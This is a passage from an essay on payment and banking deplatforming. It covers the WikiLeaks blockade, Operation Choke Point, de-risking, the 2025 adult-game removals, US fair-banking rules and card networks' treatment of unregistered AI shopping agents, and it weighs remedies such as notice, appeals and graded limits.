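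WikiLeaks said its donations fell from around €100,000 a month in 2010 to €6,000 a month in 2011, according to Finextra's *WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight 'financial blockade' as funds dwindle*. WikiLeaks suspended publication to focus on fighting the financial blockade. Donations might have fallen anyway as public attention moved on, but probably not by 94%.

The legal remedy was slow. WikiLeaks collected card donations through a company called DataCell. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland, had unlawfully ended its contract with DataCell, according to Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013). Valitor had 15 days to resume payments or face a fine of about $6,830 a day. By then the blockade had lasted 28 months, and WikiLeaks had lost about €2.6 million if donations would otherwise have stayed at €100,000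 a month. WikiLeaks itself estimated the loss at more than $20 million, presumably because it expected that the cables would have attracted far more money.

A Reykjavik court later awarded DataCell and WikiLeaks' publisher about $10 million, and Valitor planned to appeal, according to News Sniffer's *Iceland court orders Visa & Mastercard partner Valitor to pay $10mn*. But the case depended on one local contract. The European Commission did not stop payment companies from blocking other organisations, although the European Parliament had asked it to act.

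People disagree about whether WikiLeaks was a lawful user. Its founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose US defence information, more than 13 years after the payment companies made their decision.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began to pursue fraud through banks, much as the spam research suggested. In Operation Choke Point, the department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies it suspected of handling money for dishonest sellers. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by a payment company's customers, including online payday lenders.

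The controversy was about lawful sellers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of "high-risk" types of merchant that included firearms dealers, pornography and payday loans alongside scams. It withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general found in 2015 that the FDIC had played little part in the operation, but that the list had led some bankers to think the agency disapproved of those customers. The Justice Department had ended the operation by August 2017. In a 2019 settlement with payday lenders, the FDIC acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies.

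A bank may drop a lawful customer without an order if it thinks its regulator would prefer that, so it is hard to say how many account closures the operation caused.

### When banks leave a whole group

Banks also abandon groups of customers for commercial reasons, a practice called de-risking. Suppose a bank earns £20 a year from each legitimate account and loses £5,000 on each account held by a fraudster. If one in 200 applicants in a group is a fraudster, the bank earns £3,980 from the other 199 and loses £5,000. It does better by refusing all 200, unless it can cheaply identify the fraudster.

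The British refund rules strengthen this incentive, because banks share the cost of the refund when they accept a fraudster but usually pay nothing when they wrongly refuse an honest applicant.

In 2013 Barclays told several money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, through which many Somalis in Britain sent money to relatives. Dahabshiil won a court order that kept its account open temporarily, and the two sides settled in 2014. Whole countries can also lose connections to foreign banks. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of banks abroad, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose.

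British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to data from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Many of these closures were surely justified, but if even 2% were mistakes, banks wrongly closed nearly 7,000 accounts that year.

After the politician Nigel Farage complained that the bank Coutts had closed his accounts over his views, the FCA asked 34 firms why they closed, suspended or refused accounts. According to the FCA, the firms cited customers' expressed opinions in four cases and reported four more complaints about this. The regulator followed these up and found no account closed mainly for political beliefs. This is only moderately reassuring, because the firms supplied the reasons themselves. The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report* notes that a few closures happened because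 firms had decided not to serve a particular area, or because of the cost of complying with financial-crime rules.

### The removal of adult games

A 2025 campaign showed how quickly a complaint to the card networks can affect people who have no contract with them. On July 11 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexualised media, asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop processing payments for gaming sites that hosted games about rape, incest and child abuse. Four days later Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned certain adult content. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* reports that Collective Shout based its claim about "hundreds" of such games on tags added by users.

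Itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers, went further and hid all its adult content from search without warning creators. This affected over 20,000 titles, according to Notebookcheck. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that it had over two million product pages and could not rely on users' tags to identify the forbidden ones. It added that it was too small to push back, and that losing PayPal would have prevented it from paying many of its creators, including those who made nothing sexual.

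Nobody accepted responsibility for the decision. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) says the company had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) reports that Mastercard had declined to talk directly to Valve, which owns Steam. Valve told the site that payment companies had rejected its policy of selling legal games and had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. Both accounts could be true, because a network can write a vague rule and leave it to payment companies, which risk a fine if they are too lenient, to interpret it strictly.

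Itch.io began restoring free adult games at the end of July and looked for other payment companies to handle the rest. Customers kept access to games they had already bought.

### Private rules without a public process

Natasha Tusikov, who studies internet regulation, examined an earlier version of this system in her chapter *Revenue Chokepoints*. In agreements that were not legally binding, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard agreed to stop serving websites that sold counterfeit goods, and Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to stop supplying them with advertising. Tusikov argues that these agreements introduced much of what the Stop Online Piracy Act would have required, although Congress had abandoned that bill after public protests. She warns that companies with so much freedom to decide what is "inappropriate" may cut off lawful sites, by accident or on purpose.

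The pharmacy and software campaigns fit her description, because the card network acted on a brand owner's complaint and no judge heard the seller's side.

The defence is that the complaints worked because they did not go through a court. Nearly all the accounts that drew complaints went out of use within 30 days, whereas WikiLeaks waited 28 months for a ruling. A remedy that takes two years is useless against a fake shop meant to disappear within weeks. A court might also have had no power over a seller in Russia with a bank in Azerbaijan.

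Speed is a good reason to let a company suspend an account before a hearing, but a weaker reason for having no hearing afterwards. In the counterfeit cases, a test purchase produced evidence that anyone could check. A test purchase could not settle the cases of WikiLeaks and the adult games, which involved judgements about what was acceptable.

### The American fair-banking order

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". It told bank regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the possibility that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to find and correct unlawful refusals. Nelson and Moran (2025), in *Executive Order Briefing*, add that it called for affected customers to get their accounts back. Several agencies then acted:

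- In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that refusing customers over their political or religious views might be an unfair or deceptive practice. Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, call this a meaningful expansion of the government's campaign.
- In April the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finalised a rule that they would no longer penalise a bank over reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026).
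- By June federal prosecutors were demanding records of account closures from banks.
- In October the OCC published its review of the nine largest national banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised to take action. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether the bureau has the authority.

The OCC found that all nine of the largest national banks had policies that may have restricted customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. The restricted industries included coal, firearms, tobacco, private detention centres and crypto, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

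Some individual cases are persuasive. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. Staff at JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer and later removed references to the retailer's politics from the bank's records.

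The evidence shows that such refusals happened, and the head of the OCC called it "irrefutable". But the OCC could not say how common they were, even after reading nearly 100,000 complaints, and politics may not have caused some of the refusals. The OCC also accepted that money-laundering rules can justify refusing a customer, but warned that banks could use them as a pretext.

Political pressure can also cause closures. In *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, Berry (June 2026) reported that banks had recently and abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 American consumers. Experts thought the banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies. A rule against political refusals may therefore protect some customers while the same government makes banks wary of serving others.

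### Agents without an approved company behind them

Fair-banking rules protect people's beliefs and lawful businesses. They would probably not help someone whose payment fails because a network doesn't recognise their software.

Visa and Mastercard's schemes accept only registered agents, and a volunteer project that publishes an open-source agent may have no business number or acquiring bank to register with. Even if it could apply, approval would cost it more per user than it would cost a large company. If approval required $20,000 of legal and security work, a company with a million users would pay two cents per user, while a project with 500 users would pay $40.

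So far, the exclusion of lawful users with unregistered agents is mostly a potential harm, because agents make few card purchases and unregistered ones can often still pay by card. But as more legitimate agents carry credentials, shops will lose less business by refusing those without them. This will shut out hobbyists, privacy-minded users and small developers as well as fraudsters. Stablecoins are an alternative, though few sellers accept them from agents.

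Some websites already block AI agents. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms to keep the search company Glean from using data in Slack. Boulos argues that people need their own agents to compare prices, filter social media and otherwise deal with companies that already use AI on them. If those companies decide which agents get access, they can exclude the ones that threaten their profits.

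Boulos thinks existing law cannot fix this. Antitrust law deals with monopolies, but refusing outside software is common across the industry. Discrimination law protects particular groups, whereas these blocks affect everyone. He therefore proposes a right for people to access their own data and the digital systems they depend on, whatever tool they use. He has an interest in the outcome as head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents.

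The card networks' best reply concerns fraud and liability. When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the seller or a bank may have to bear the loss. A registered agent comes with a record of what the cardholder allowed and a company that can investigate or switch the agent off, while an unknown program may have neither. A law that required shops to accept every agent could therefore make them bear losses they couldn't control.

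This is a good argument for requiring proof of permission but a weaker one for approving each developer, because the operator of the invented shoe shop could also use an approved agent. A network could instead rely on the user's signature, as Google's AP2 does. It could accept a signed purchase of up to, say, $100 from an unregistered agent and let the cardholder agree to bear the loss if the agent makes a mistake. The network would still need separate checks for stolen cards.

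Boulos's right would need a carefully worded exception for fraud. If a platform only had to allege fraud, it could exclude any competitor, but if it had to prove fraud first, it would often act too late. A workable rule would let the platform block an agent immediately for something the agent had done, then require the platform to produce the evidence.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

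Notice and reasons help an honest customer find another supplier or correct a mistake. In 2023 the British government decided to raise the minimum notice for closing a payment account from 60 to 90 days, and the change applies to contracts made since late April 2026. The exceptions for suspected crime are necessary, because if the shoe shop earns $1,000 a day, 90 days' notice would let its operator earn another $90,000. But the same exceptions also apply to customers wrongly suspected of fraud. American banks may give reasons as long as they don't reveal a suspicious activity report, but they don't have to. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that they should have to.

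An appeal can help those customers, provided somebody who was not involved in the original decision reviews the evidence. In the Icelandic case, an appeal to a court succeeded but came too late. There is little evidence on faster appeals within companies, and agents create a new difficulty, because a fraudster's agent can write a convincing appeal for every closed account. Companies could ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as an invoice that the supplier confirms.

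Graded limits are easier to support. Britain's basic bank accounts let people make and receive payments without an overdraft, so a bank can serve someone it would not lend to. In 2024 the FCA urged banks to make these accounts easier to get and to accept other documents from people without standard ID, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA sets out expectations and next steps for bank account access* (2024). But a basic account limits debt more than fraud, so a cap on payments or a delay before withdrawal would be more useful for a questionable seller or an unregistered agent. Itch.io also imposed a partial restriction when it hid pages without deleting customers' purchases, although creators still lost sales.

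A suspension should also expire unless the company can justify it. British authorities usually answer banks' requests for consent within days, which suggests a first check need not take weeks. The daily fine in the Icelandic ruling is a useful model because it made delay expensive for the company that had refused service.

Published statistics would show which companies make the most mistakes, if they included successful appeals as well as closures. The OCC struggled to count refusals even with 420,000 pages of bank documents, which suggests that companies need to record their reasons in a standard form at the time of each decision. Publication alone may not change much, because British banks responded more to having to pay refunds than to having their fraud figures published. Compensation for wrongful closures might, like refunds, change how companies behave, and it would counter banks'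 incentive to refuse whole groups.

The law still sets only weak limits on refusing customers. British law provides no universal right to an account, as Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023) notes, and firms may refuse customers for commercial reasons. The American rule on reputation risk restrains regulators more than banks. Banks can also be refused accounts themselves. In November 2026 the US Supreme Court left in place a ruling against Custodia, a crypto-focused bank in Wyoming, that lets Federal Reserve banks deny accounts to legally eligible institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026).

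Under a stricter standard, a bank that fears a lawsuit may keep a fraudster it should have dropped. The duty to justify a refusal could therefore grow with the company's power over the customer. A registrar that refuses to sell a $10 domain does little harm if hundreds of others sell the same thing. A card network that refuses an agent, or a payment company that can close an entire marketplace, should have to show what the customer did wrong.
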